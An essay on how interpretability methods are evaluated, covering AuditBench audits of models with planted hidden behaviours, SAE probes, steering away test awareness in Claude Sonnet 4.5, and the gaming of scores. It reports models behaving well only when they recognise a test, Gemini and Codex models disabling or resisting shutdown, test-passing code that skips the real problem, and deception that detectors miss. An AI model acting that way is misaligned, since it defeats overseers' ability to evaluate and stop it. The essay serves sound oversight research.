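The three best tools all take the target model out of its usual role. Text completion has it continue a piece of raw text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling dictates the first words of its answer. In the batch versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. When the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers wrote user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With user sampling, the agent identified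 the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of that model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the tools that look inside the model helped.

The averages conceal how much depends on the target's training. Batch text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its average on the models trained on conversations must be

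$$\frac{4\times 58.0-86.6-82.6}{2}=31.4\%$$

On those models it was only slightly better than plain conversation. A tool that has a model continue documents is well suited to exposing what the model learned from documents.

The five tools that use the model's internals were most useful on the easiest targets. For models with document training and the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the two groups with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. SAEs helped little on any group.

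SAEs seemed to help with one model that opposes AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose active features concerned AI governance and regulation. If the SAE made no difference, fewer than 1% of models would show a gap this large, but the chance that at least one of the 56 models would show one is up to about a third. Luck is a less likely explanation because the features were relevant to the behaviour. Batch text completion and batch prefilling still did better, with 15 successes each.

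### Why good evidence may not help

Running the full agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool by itself. In one test, a language model saw all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge was told the behaviour and decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

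Agents often neglect a useful tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion one prompt at a time, the agent never used it. The batch version reliably exposes behaviours that the agent found in only about 15% of these runs. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often supplied words that the target would probably have said anyway. The batch tools work better partly because they make these choices for the agent.

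A tool can also distract the agent from methods that work. Petri holds long conversations with a target and summarizes the most suspicious ones. With these summaries, the agent identified the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that relied on conversation. Steering models toward honesty caused a similar problem, because they often admitted to misalignment they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

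The remaining difficulty is coming up with the right hypothesis. For example, one model writes programs that pass specific tests without solving the underlying problem. The SAE tool returned a directly relevant feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

This last failure matters most for explanation scores. A detection scorer, like the judge in the second test, is given a description and only has to decide what fits it. The investigator has to notice one label among many and work out what it implies, which is harder. The label about programming formats might deserve a very high score and still not lead anyone to the cheating.

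### Looking for a problem that already has a name

Sometimes an overseer knows exactly what to look for, such as requests for help with something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads an activation $x$ and outputs a probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

where training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. An SAE probe replaces $x$ with the strengths of a few SAE features. If each feature stands for a single concept, SAE probes should need fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar text.

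In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether classifiers built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could detect harmful intent in prompts unlike their training examples. These classifiers did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also take little compute. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this result.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison with 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another. They asked what a practitioner who already has five ordinary methods would gain by adding SAE probes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data:

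$$\text{gain}=\text{AUC}(\text{best method, with SAE probes available})-\text{AUC}(\text{best method, without them})$$

With plenty of data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average gain was slightly negative. The average gain was no better when examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. In direct comparisons with an ordinary probe, SAE probes did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse on altered test data, such as text translated into another language.

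Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce a result like an earlier one from Anthropic, which slightly favoured SAE probes. When SAE probes and ordinary methods both read only the last token of a text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use every token, and fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could too. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, so they depend on a handful of cases, although the paper mentions 60 tasks for this experiment.

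They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, when researchers were competing to improve reconstruction. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant, so the competition seems to have achieved little on this task. The companion post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

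The study also shows how labels can mislead an overseer. One feature distinguished Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An overseer who searched the labels for Italy would have missed one of the best features for identifying Italian places.

Another feature had the apparently accurate label "mentions of living rooms". The feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase. The label would do well in a detection test on English text, so such a test wouldn't reveal this limitation.

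A small experiment tested whether labels could help decide which features to keep in an SAE probe. OpenAI's o1 model read the labels of the probe's eight features and ranked them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on altered test data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. For a third task, the paper concludes that all eight features were necessary. The labels helped in the first two tasks, but the gains recovered only a small part of what the probes had lost on the altered data.

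SAEs looked more promising for finding errors in a dataset. One feature that fires on ungrammatical text also fired on many sentences that a standard grammar dataset marks as correct, and many of those sentences were mislabeled. On mislabeled sentences, the feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the same data. However, examining the sentences where the probe disagreed with the dataset revealed the same problem, so an overseer wouldn't have needed an SAE to find it.

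### When the model knows it is being tested

The most consequential use of interpretability in an audit so far involved neither an SAE nor a label. In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it deliberately behaved well when it did.

Anthropic's researchers responded by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They subtracted a direction $v$ associated with awareness of being tested:

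$$x' = x-\alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to find such a direction is to take the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that says it is undergoing a test and on a similar prompt that doesn't. With this change, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%.

The 8% could be too low, because steering removed only part of the awareness. It could also be too high if the steering disturbed the model in other ways, so such experiments need a comparison with random directions of the same strength. Still, the steering changed the conclusion of an audit. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions.

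NLAs can help detect a model's awareness of being tested when the model doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on its website. On a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned being tested.

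A model's awareness of being tested can't be observed directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of it changed as expected. The measure rose when they steered the model toward awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but not to estimate how often awareness occurs. In one test, where the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model's responses openly expressed it, apparently because a random sample of 50 tokens from a long response can easily miss the relevant passage.

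The same team used NLAs to investigate why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one example, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, supported this account. The explanations were useful here because they provided a testable hypothesis, even though NLAs often get details wrong.

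### Do higher-scoring labels lead to better audits?

None of these studies compares investigators' success with the scores of the labels they used, so we can't tell from them whether an overseer should prefer a dictionary whose labels average 0.9 to one whose labels average 0.7. The closest comparison is among Anthropic's three NLAs. The one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but did best on four of five tests of what its explanations reveal. But the three NLAs explain different models, so the comparison is only weak evidence about whether a higher FVE is useful.

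Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to connect formal measures with real tasks. They imagined a large table with a row for each task, a column for each method, and the method's success on the task in each cell. Researchers could look for properties that successful methods share. AuditBench nearly supplies such a table, with 56 rows and 13 columns, but only one of its tools relies on SAE labels. Testing label scores requires many methods that differ only in their labels.

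Suppose researchers take one SAE and write several complete sets of labels for it, using explainers of varying quality. They score each set by detection, once with random inactive texts and once with near misses such as texts about single animals. The AuditBench agent then investigates the same targets with each set. Since the features, the targets and the agent don't change, any consistent difference in success must come from the labels. As a control, one set should be good labels shuffled among the features.

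If $p$ is the chance of success on target $m$ with a set of labels whose average score is $s$, the researchers could fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a_m+b\,s$$

The term $a_m$ accounts for some targets being easier than others, and $b$ measures how much a higher score helps an investigator. They would estimate $b$ first for labels that nobody had selected or trained to score well, then for the best-scoring of ten labels for each feature, and finally for labels from an explainer trained on the score. A first estimate near zero would mean the score was never valid for this task, while a clear drop from a positive first estimate would be a Goodhart effect.

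AuditBench's models and agent are public, so the main cost would be running the agent. With 16 runs on each of 56 targets, or 896 per set of labels, the smallest difference between two sets that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.355\times 0.645}{896}}\approx 0.06$$

or six percentage points, if the runs are independent. SAEs barely changed the agent's average success in AuditBench, so even perfect labels might not make that much difference across all 56 models. It would be better to start with targets where SAEs help, such as the model that opposes AI regulation, or the original auditing game with an SAE trained on the right data. The researchers should confirm the benefit in new runs before choosing a target, since some of the apparent successes in the existing runs will be luck.

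## Should downstream tasks replace the scores, or can they be gamed too?

Some researchers want to skip explanation scores and judge interpretability methods by whether they help with practical tasks. A method that isn't useful is less likely to look useful when it has to find a hidden behaviour or fix a model. But task success is still a measure, and people can optimize it like any other.

### The case for tasks

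Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out the most developed version of this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post that announced the team's change of course. The team starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal towards making artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) go well. One such goal is to stop models from acting differently when they are being tested. Researchers can't experiment on future models, so they choose a proxy task on current ones, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it.

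The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince you that you were closer to the North Star. Reconstruction error fails this test. A perfect copy of a model's activations would be a great achievement, but the team doesn't expect one and couldn't say what a slightly smaller error would let anyone do. By contrast, the team learned something definite when it predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would handle unfamiliar text better and turned out to be mostly wrong.

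A proxy task can also test understanding. If a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, which anyone can check. The team warns against stating such predictions only in interpretability's own terms. It would be more impressed to learn that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail than that a feature has causal effects and seems, from the texts that activate it most, to represent awareness of testing. By this standard, a high detection score is weak evidence, because it only relates a label to a feature.

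The team also wants researchers to try simple methods first. It gives the example of an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model had finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, Gemini always complied, so they didn't need to examine the model's internals. This explanation may not hold for every model, because the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

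Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make a similar case to the whole field. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads people to take actions they would not otherwise have taken, for a goal other than interpretability. They grade such work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it has tested whether the action helps. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

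The words "would not have taken otherwise" matter because they require a comparison with whatever people would have used instead. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers grade "on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other. In effect, they want to know

$$\text{gain}=P(\text{success with the method})-P(\text{success with the best simpler alternative})$$

Whether an SAE appears to help can depend on the method it is compared with. On the AuditBench model that opposes AI regulation, the SAE's gain is $+7/16$ compared with plain conversation and $-7/16$ compared with batch text completion.

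### A lie detector that listens for confessions

Google DeepMind warns that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks too. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss every lie by a model that plans its deception without writing it out.

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and the model admits to lying in its written reasoning in 90 of them. Detector A catches all 90 admitted lies and none of the others. Detector B catches 70% of both kinds, so detector A scores higher, 90 to 70. If the model admits to a share $q$ of its lies in real use, detector A catches a share $q$ of all lies and detector B still catches 70%, so A is better only if $q>0.7$.

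This benchmark could mislead an overseer in three ways, only the last of which is a Goodhart effect. If the overseer cares only about quiet deception, the benchmark was never valid. If newer models happen to write fewer admissions, $q$ falls even though nobody has optimized anything, and detector A's benchmark score stays at 90. Finally, if a developer trains a model until detector A stops raising alarms, the model may learn to leave out the admissions and keep lying.

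In April 2026, and again in a revised version in June, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong objected that the pragmatic programme doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a task no longer measured progress toward its goal. Google DeepMind advises researchers to look regularly for flaws in their own tasks, by asking how someone could succeed at the task without advancing the goal and what happens on different data, and to change the task if necessary. The reviewer asked who should do this, when, and how. The criticism is fair, because people who have spent months on a task are badly placed to decide that it has become worthless.

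The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that such drift happens. Anthropic's alignment tests had partly become tests of whether the model could recognize a test. The researchers became suspicious because the rate of misalignment fell to 0%, but they might have accepted a fall to 3% as progress. Even the repaired measurement needs checking, because the model may have been recognizing fiction rather than tests, or the direction the researchers subtracted may have contained concepts related to misalignment.

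### How a practical job became a misleading score

SCR and TPP are based on a practical task that a person originally did. Researchers replaced the person with a language model, then made the model optional. Chanin's audit later found that SCR tended to rank better SAEs lower when many latents were deleted.

Each simplification can look harmless when researchers compare it only with the previous step. Suppose the language model's score correlates at 0.8 with how well a person could do the job. On the debiasing task, the fully automatic score did correlate at 0.81 with the language model's, but its correlation with the person's success could still be as low as

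$$0.8\times 0.81-\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.81^2)}\approx 0.30$$

The link between the final score and the job can therefore be weak even when the two links connecting them are strong. The 0.8 is invented, because nobody measured how well the scores predicted a person's success. Without that measurement, SCR isn't a clear case of Goodhart's law, since it may have been a poor guide to the original job from the moment it became automatic. Auditing tasks could also become poor guides to their original job, since language models already do both the investigating and the grading.

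### Winning an audit without investigating

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench's models and agent so that others could measure progress with them. If toolmakers start to compete on AuditBench, they could improve their results in several ways without getting better at real audits.

The simplest is to know the answers. AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours and allows ten guesses per investigation. An agent that had memorized the list could name ten of them without asking the model anything, and would be right

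$$\frac{10}{14}\approx 71\%$$

of the time, which beats the 58% success rate of the best tool. The original agent evidently didn't do this, since it succeeded only about a third of the time through conversation. But the list is public now, and future agents may have read it in training.

Allowing several guesses also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect guesses, a run with ten incorrect guesses would have a $1-0.98^{10}\approx 18\%$ chance of counting as a success. This would raise every tool's result but probably not change the ranking, unless some tools lead the agent to guess more vaguely. A lenient judge would reward vagueness by accepting "the model flatters people" when the correct answer is "the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers". The guess is broader than the answer in roughly the way that "animals"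 is broader than "plural animal names".

All 56 models in AuditBench have something to hide, so an agent loses nothing by always reporting a problem. In a real audit, false alarms matter a great deal. Suppose one model in 50 has a serious hidden behaviour, and an agent finds it 58% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 20% of the harmless models. The share of its alarms that are real is then

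$$\frac{0.02\times 0.58}{0.02\times 0.58+0.98\times 0.20}\approx 6\%$$

The 20% is made up, and a benchmark without harmless models can't supply the real figure.

Toolmakers could also specialize in detecting the traces left by planting a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that behaviours taught through artificial documents are easier to find than those taught through example conversations. To raise its average score, a team could build better tools for getting models to continue such documents, but those tools would be useless against a behaviour that arose another way. Google DeepMind's team calls Anthropic's original auditing game "far from a perfect proxy" because the investigators had a dataset that contained the suspicious documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search, which the Google DeepMind team doubts would work on a real hidden goal.

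A poor result can also mislead. Success in AuditBench depends on the agent as much as on the tool, and the agent often ignored or misread good evidence. A more capable investigator might do much better with the same SAE labels. So a failed audit is weaker evidence against a set of explanations than a successful audit is for them.

### Does judging by results crowd out understanding?

Even a task that nobody games might reward the wrong research. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh describes one scoreboard for whether researchers have learned something real about how a model works and another for whether a chosen number has improved. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to keep both, but Yogesh expects the second to take over because it is easier to read. Methods that look inside a model also have to beat methods such as prompting, which take less work. Only research that does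 so survives, even if another project would have taught people more.

Yogesh cites Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) as a method that could fail on both measures. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of an explanation, and an explanation may describe reasoning that isn't in the activation at all. The first half of this criticism is right, and Anthropic's researchers make the same point. The second half is too pessimistic about the practical value of NLAs so far, since they helped agents win an auditing game.

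The DeepMind team's own decision to give SAE research a lower priority after poor results on practical tasks is a better example of crowding out than NLAs, which attracted attention and weren't abandoned for lack of results. Whether that decision was a loss depends on what further work on SAEs would have revealed, which nobody can observe.

The team responds to this objection that a task can be about understanding, as with the prediction about refusal. It also relaxes the demand for baselines when a project aims to explain something rather than offer a better method. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) goes further and proposes tasks that nobody could do well without learning about a model's internal structure, such as predicting the effects of interventions. The paper describes a system in which an encoder compresses activations into a short list of concepts and a decoder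 answers questions about the model's behaviour using only this list.

This is a promising way to combine the two scoreboards, but it turns the task into a training objective, which is the strongest kind of optimization pressure. The encoder and decoder could converge on concepts that improve their performance but mislead a person, as an NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor can. The post suggests adding a reward for how well people perform using the assistant's answers, but with another language model in place of the people, which would bring back an automated explanation score.

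### Research that nobody could have justified in advance

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote the leading critical comment on Google DeepMind's post. He argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world even after they had developed their theories, let alone before.

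Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps, and that many people think such steps can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Ngo thought that engineering-style work can do harm and helps only if people get lucky, though he did not claim that everyone is doomed without a deep theory of intelligence. They therefore disagree largely about how hard it is to make AI safe, which no result in interpretability has settled.

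The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to pursue it. But they think too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. They recommend setting a time limit on exploration and then looking for a task that confirms the insight. They aim for two weeks, though they say the right length varies.

A simple model shows what this advice depends on. Suppose one idea in twenty is great, and it takes 26 fortnights to see any idea through. A patient researcher finishes every idea. An impatient one drops an idea after a fortnight unless it shows promise, which happens with probability $s$ for great ideas and $f$ for poor ones. The impatient researcher completes more great ideas per year if

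$$\frac{0.05\,s}{1+25\,(0.05\,s+0.95\,f)}>\frac{0.05}{26}$$

$s$ only has to exceed 4% if poor ideas never look promising, but 23% if a fifth of them do. Newton's ideas might well have failed a two-week check, but the advice can still be right for most researchers if most great ideas show some promise early. Nobody has measured $s$ for interpretability.

David Bau, an interpretability researcher, also defended undirected work. When a workshop asked for an opinion on the pragmatic programme, Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) responded with the story of glassmaking in Venice. Orgad and colleagues summarize Bau as arguing that we don't yet know which techniques will lead to useful insights. They say they don't disagree, because they want the field to track practical value without requiring every project to have it immediately.

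Their paper even contains evidence for Bau's side. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory that looks up stored facts. The work recommended no specific action, but by 2022 other researchers were using the idea to edit facts inside models. This is one success chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't show how many similar projects led nowhere.

### Exploring first and testing last

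Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which steered Sonnet 4.5 during its audit, takes an approach between these positions. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The team began the steering work because it was curious what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. In a related project, researchers spent a month or two exploring the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays, without a clear goal. They then found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent this character, and only afterwards asked whether strengthening it could make a model harder to manipulate.

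In experiments that steered Sonnet to suppress its awareness of being tested, it made sense to optimize the steering for that suppression and to measure the rate of misalignment only as an outcome. Several steering vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning the test but didn't make it blackmail anyone. If the researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most misalignment, they could have found one that simply makes a model behave badly, and the measured rate would have been meaningless.

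A downstream task can still make an insight look better than it is if researchers choose the task after they have had the insight, which Google DeepMind allows. If a worthless insight has a 5% chance of passing any one task, and a researcher tries ten unrelated tasks, it has a $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$ chance of passing at least one. The DeepMind team thinks that exploring so freely works for Lindsey's group because the group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and doesn't expect the same to hold for most of its readers.

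### What the two sides disagree about

Almost everyone wants both kinds of research to continue, so much of the debate is about how much to emphasize each. The remaining disagreements are more substantial, and evidence could settle some of them.

One open question is whether anyone can measure understanding apart from its uses. Leo Gao, who leads work on ambitious interpretability at OpenAI, thinks so. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) proposes replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from explanations and checking whether the model still works. The ablation scoring of 2023 applied the same idea to a single neuron. Gao reports that the strongest such metrics give every existing method a score of exactly zero. Nobody has gamed them, but researchers can't yet use them to tell a better method from a worse one, so they have to use weaker versions.

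Gao points to progress on the weaker versions. A 2022 study explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. For behaviours of similar complexity, Gao's team now needs about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new work, as Gao partly acknowledges, because its circuits come from small models that the team trained to be easy to interpret. One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, since a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could invalidate an answer.

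Metrics of this kind can give false explanations high scores. With NLAs, explanations full of false claims rebuilt activations almost as well as ordinary ones, because the reconstructor had learned to read them. Gao's test would be more convincing if the simulator had never been trained alongside the explainer. The Google DeepMind team would still want results on practical tasks, even from the most ambitious methods.

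People also disagree about how soon they need results. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models and so prefers knowledge that will outlast them. The evidence is mostly forecasts, but past cases show that basic research can lead to useful results well within ten years. Fact editing followed Geva and colleagues' work within about a year. Orgad and colleagues credit the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue patterns it has already seen, with influencing the design of the Mamba architecture two or three years later.

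The most important disagreement for auditing is whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones. Google DeepMind values models with planted behaviours because researchers know the right answer, but it holds projects that use them to a higher standard, since an investigation may end up studying quirks of how the behaviour was planted. AuditBench supports this caution. Auditing success in that benchmark varies greatly between two ways of planting the same behaviour, so it could easily vary as much between planted and natural behaviours.

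Simple methods did well in the natural cases, as they did in AuditBench. A direction taken from a single pair of prompts was enough for Sonnet 4.5, and reading the model's written reasoning was enough for Gemini. But in both cases the researchers already knew what looked suspicious and had to explain it, whereas AuditBench's agent had to discover a problem without an initial clue. A closer comparison would test the same tools on flaws that developers noticed in real models only after release, with investigators who had never heard of those flaws. Such flaws would make good tests only for a while, because the training data of later language models may include descriptions of them.

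## Which research practices keep a score informative?

Auditing tasks take time to build and become less useful once investigators know the answers, so researchers will probably keep making most everyday decisions with scores that are easy to compute. Some practices change the test to make those scores harder to misread, while others limit what people can gain by optimizing for it.

### Beating a rule that never reads the label

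Chen proposes that researchers report each score next to the best result of any rule that ignores both the label and the text. Such a rule uses only how the test items were made, for example how many tokens carry marks. If $\mathcal{G}$ is a set of such rules, chosen in advance, a score counts as evidence about a label $e$ only if

$$\text{score}(e)>\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\text{score}(g)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{score}(\tilde e)\le\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\text{score}(g)$$

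where $\tilde e$ is a label taken from another feature. The first condition catches items that give away the answer. The second catches a scorer that does well whatever label it receives.

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs fail the first condition, because counting marks outperforms the language models that scored the runs. This is a reason to repair the items rather than discard the labels. On ordinary web text cut at random points, the scorer Jev met both conditions, but it barely met the second, since shuffled labels scored 0.013 and the best rule that always picks the same position scored 0.015. Researchers should therefore apply the second condition with a margin of error.

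For simulation, Chen also recommends separating credit for finding the right text from credit for finding the right token. If $B$ is the share of the true activity's variance that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ the same share for the predictions, the correlation splits exactly into two parts:

$$r=\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;r_{\text{within}}+\sqrt{B\hat B}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' averages. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Jev beat GPT-4's simulations by 0.037, but 0.027 of that came from the between-text part. Jev was mostly better at predicting which texts would activate a neuron, and only slightly better at predicting where in a text the neuron would activate.

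The rules take almost no compute because they need no language model, while shuffled labels double the amount of scoring. But a shuffled label usually comes from an unrelated feature, so an overly broad label like "animals" would easily pass for a feature that represents plural animal names. The comparison also misses any giveaway that nobody thought to include in $\mathcal{G}$.

### Training the same dictionary on a random model

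Heap and colleagues want researchers to routinely compare a trained model with the same model after randomly redrawing its weights, as they did. This comparison identifies high average scores that don't depend on what the model has learned.

The choice of random model affects how hard this test is. On several standard measures, SAEs for models with redrawn weights resembled SAEs for trained models more closely than SAEs for untrained models did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the redrawn weights keep the scale of the trained ones. A team that compares its SAE only with one for an untrained model may therefore be choosing the easier baseline.

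Most of the compute goes to training another SAE, which took Chanin about three hours on one H100 graphics processor for each SAE trained on 300 million tokens. Randomizing the SAE itself and adjusting it to have the same number of active features takes less compute. In Chanin's test, the randomized SAE scored 0.694 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.790 for the trained one. A gain of 0.01 is therefore about a tenth of the gap between the random SAE and the trained one, which is hard to see from the score alone.

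When an SAE scores higher than a random-model baseline, we know that training made a difference to the score, but not whether that difference matters to an overseer. An SAE that only matches the baseline may still contain valuable features that don't show up in the average.

### Telling a feature from its neighbours

McCann proposes a discrimination score to catch labels that fit many features equally well. For a feature $f$, the researcher finds the $k$ other features whose activity overlaps most with it, and collects these in a set $\mathcal{D}(f)$. For each neighbour $g$, the researcher draws texts $t^+$ that activate $f$ but not $g$, and texts $t^-$ that activate $g$ but not $f$. A language model $J$ reads the label $E(f)$ and estimates the probability that each text activates the feature:

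$$S_{\text{disc}}(f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{D}(f)}\mathbb{E}_{(t^+,t^-)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{J(t^+,E(f))>J(t^-,E(f))\}\Big]$$

The score is the share of pairs in which the right text gets the higher probability. Suppose the plural-animals feature has eight close neighbours, six of which fire on texts about a single animal and two on other plurals such as "tables". With the label "animals", the judge has to guess in the first six cases and is right in the other two, so the score is

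$$\frac{6\times 0.5+2\times 1}{8}\approx 0.63$$

"Plural animal names" would score 1.0, a difference that detection with random inactive texts missed.

McCann estimates that eight neighbours with four pairs each cost roughly 32 times as much as a single detection score. At the prices Paulo and colleagues reported, that is about 19 cents per feature, or $190 for a sample of 1,000. If the judge reads several texts per call, the cost might be only about three times that of a detection score, because the 32 pairs contain 64 texts and a detection test like the one van der Ben and colleagues ran already uses 20.

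McCann hasn't run the score, and its formula has some problems. If the judge gives both texts the same probability, the formula counts the pair as wrong, so a vague label would score 0.5 only if ties got half credit. Larger dictionaries probably contain closer neighbours, which would lower a larger SAE's score even if its labels were equally good. Two features that fire on exactly the same texts supply no pairs.

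McCann's alternative, which needs no new calls to a language model, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", which 101 features share, drops to 0.009. But an explainer could escape the penalty by rewording the label as "nouns in the plural".

### Repeating the measurement

van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check that researchers run before interpreting their scores. They repeat the evaluation several times, changing only one thing, by default the random draw of texts. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the top-ranked features overlap at least twice as much as chance would produce. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the top features from two draws, the overlap is

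$$J(T_A,T_B)=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{|T_A\cup T_B|}$$

The second threshold is lenient. Two random sets of ten out of 250 features share 0.4 features on average, so doubling the chance level requires an average overlap of only 0.8 features. An auditor who wants a dependable list of features to read needs far more overlap than that.

The first threshold is hard to meet. In van der Ben and colleagues' own data, none of the four scores reached 0.5 on either model when only the draw changed, so one run can't justify recommending particular features. Five fuzzing runs on 250 features would cost less than $10 at Paulo and colleagues' prices, not counting the cost of writing the labels.

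To compare two averages, researchers can use Chanin's minimum reliable difference. If $s$ is the standard deviation between repeated runs and each SAE has $S$ runs, two averages differ with 95% confidence when the gap exceeds

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\;s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

where $t$ is a multiplier that shrinks as the number of runs grows. For three runs each, the threshold is about $2.3s$, and for five runs about $1.5s$. Chanin prints 1.6 and 1.0, which are too low for this formula. With the standard deviation of 0.004 that Chanin measured for SAEBench's detection-style score, three runs can resolve a gap of about 0.009, compared with 0.016 for single runs. Chanin's repeated runs on four SAEs cost about $30 in calls to the scoring model.

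Those runs repeat only the scoring. Retraining also produces a different SAE, so a claim about a design needs several training seeds. Chanin compared four similar SAE versions on automated interpretability with three seeds. One version scored highest with two of the seeds, and a different version scored highest with the third.

Van der Ben and colleagues add a Minimum Reporting Checklist so that readers can tell whether two papers' scores are comparable. It covers the source of the texts, how the researchers sampled active examples, the number of random draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability, and takes only a few lines to fill in. The checklist should also include the scorer, the choice of inactive texts and the length of each text. With the same features and labels, Jev's average simulation score was about 0.47 on texts of 17 tokens and 0.38 on texts of 64 tokens, so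 two papers with identical entries on the current checklist could still report scores that far apart.

Van der Ben and colleagues stress that passing is a minimum condition for comparison and no guarantee of validity.

### Scoring a feature without writing a label

A rise in an explanation score can come from better features or from a better explainer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove the explainer to separate the two. In their intruder test, a person or a language model sees five short texts with some tokens highlighted. Four of the texts activate the feature at a similar strength, and the reader tries to pick out the one that doesn't activate it. The score is how often the reader picks correctly, and guessing gives 20%.

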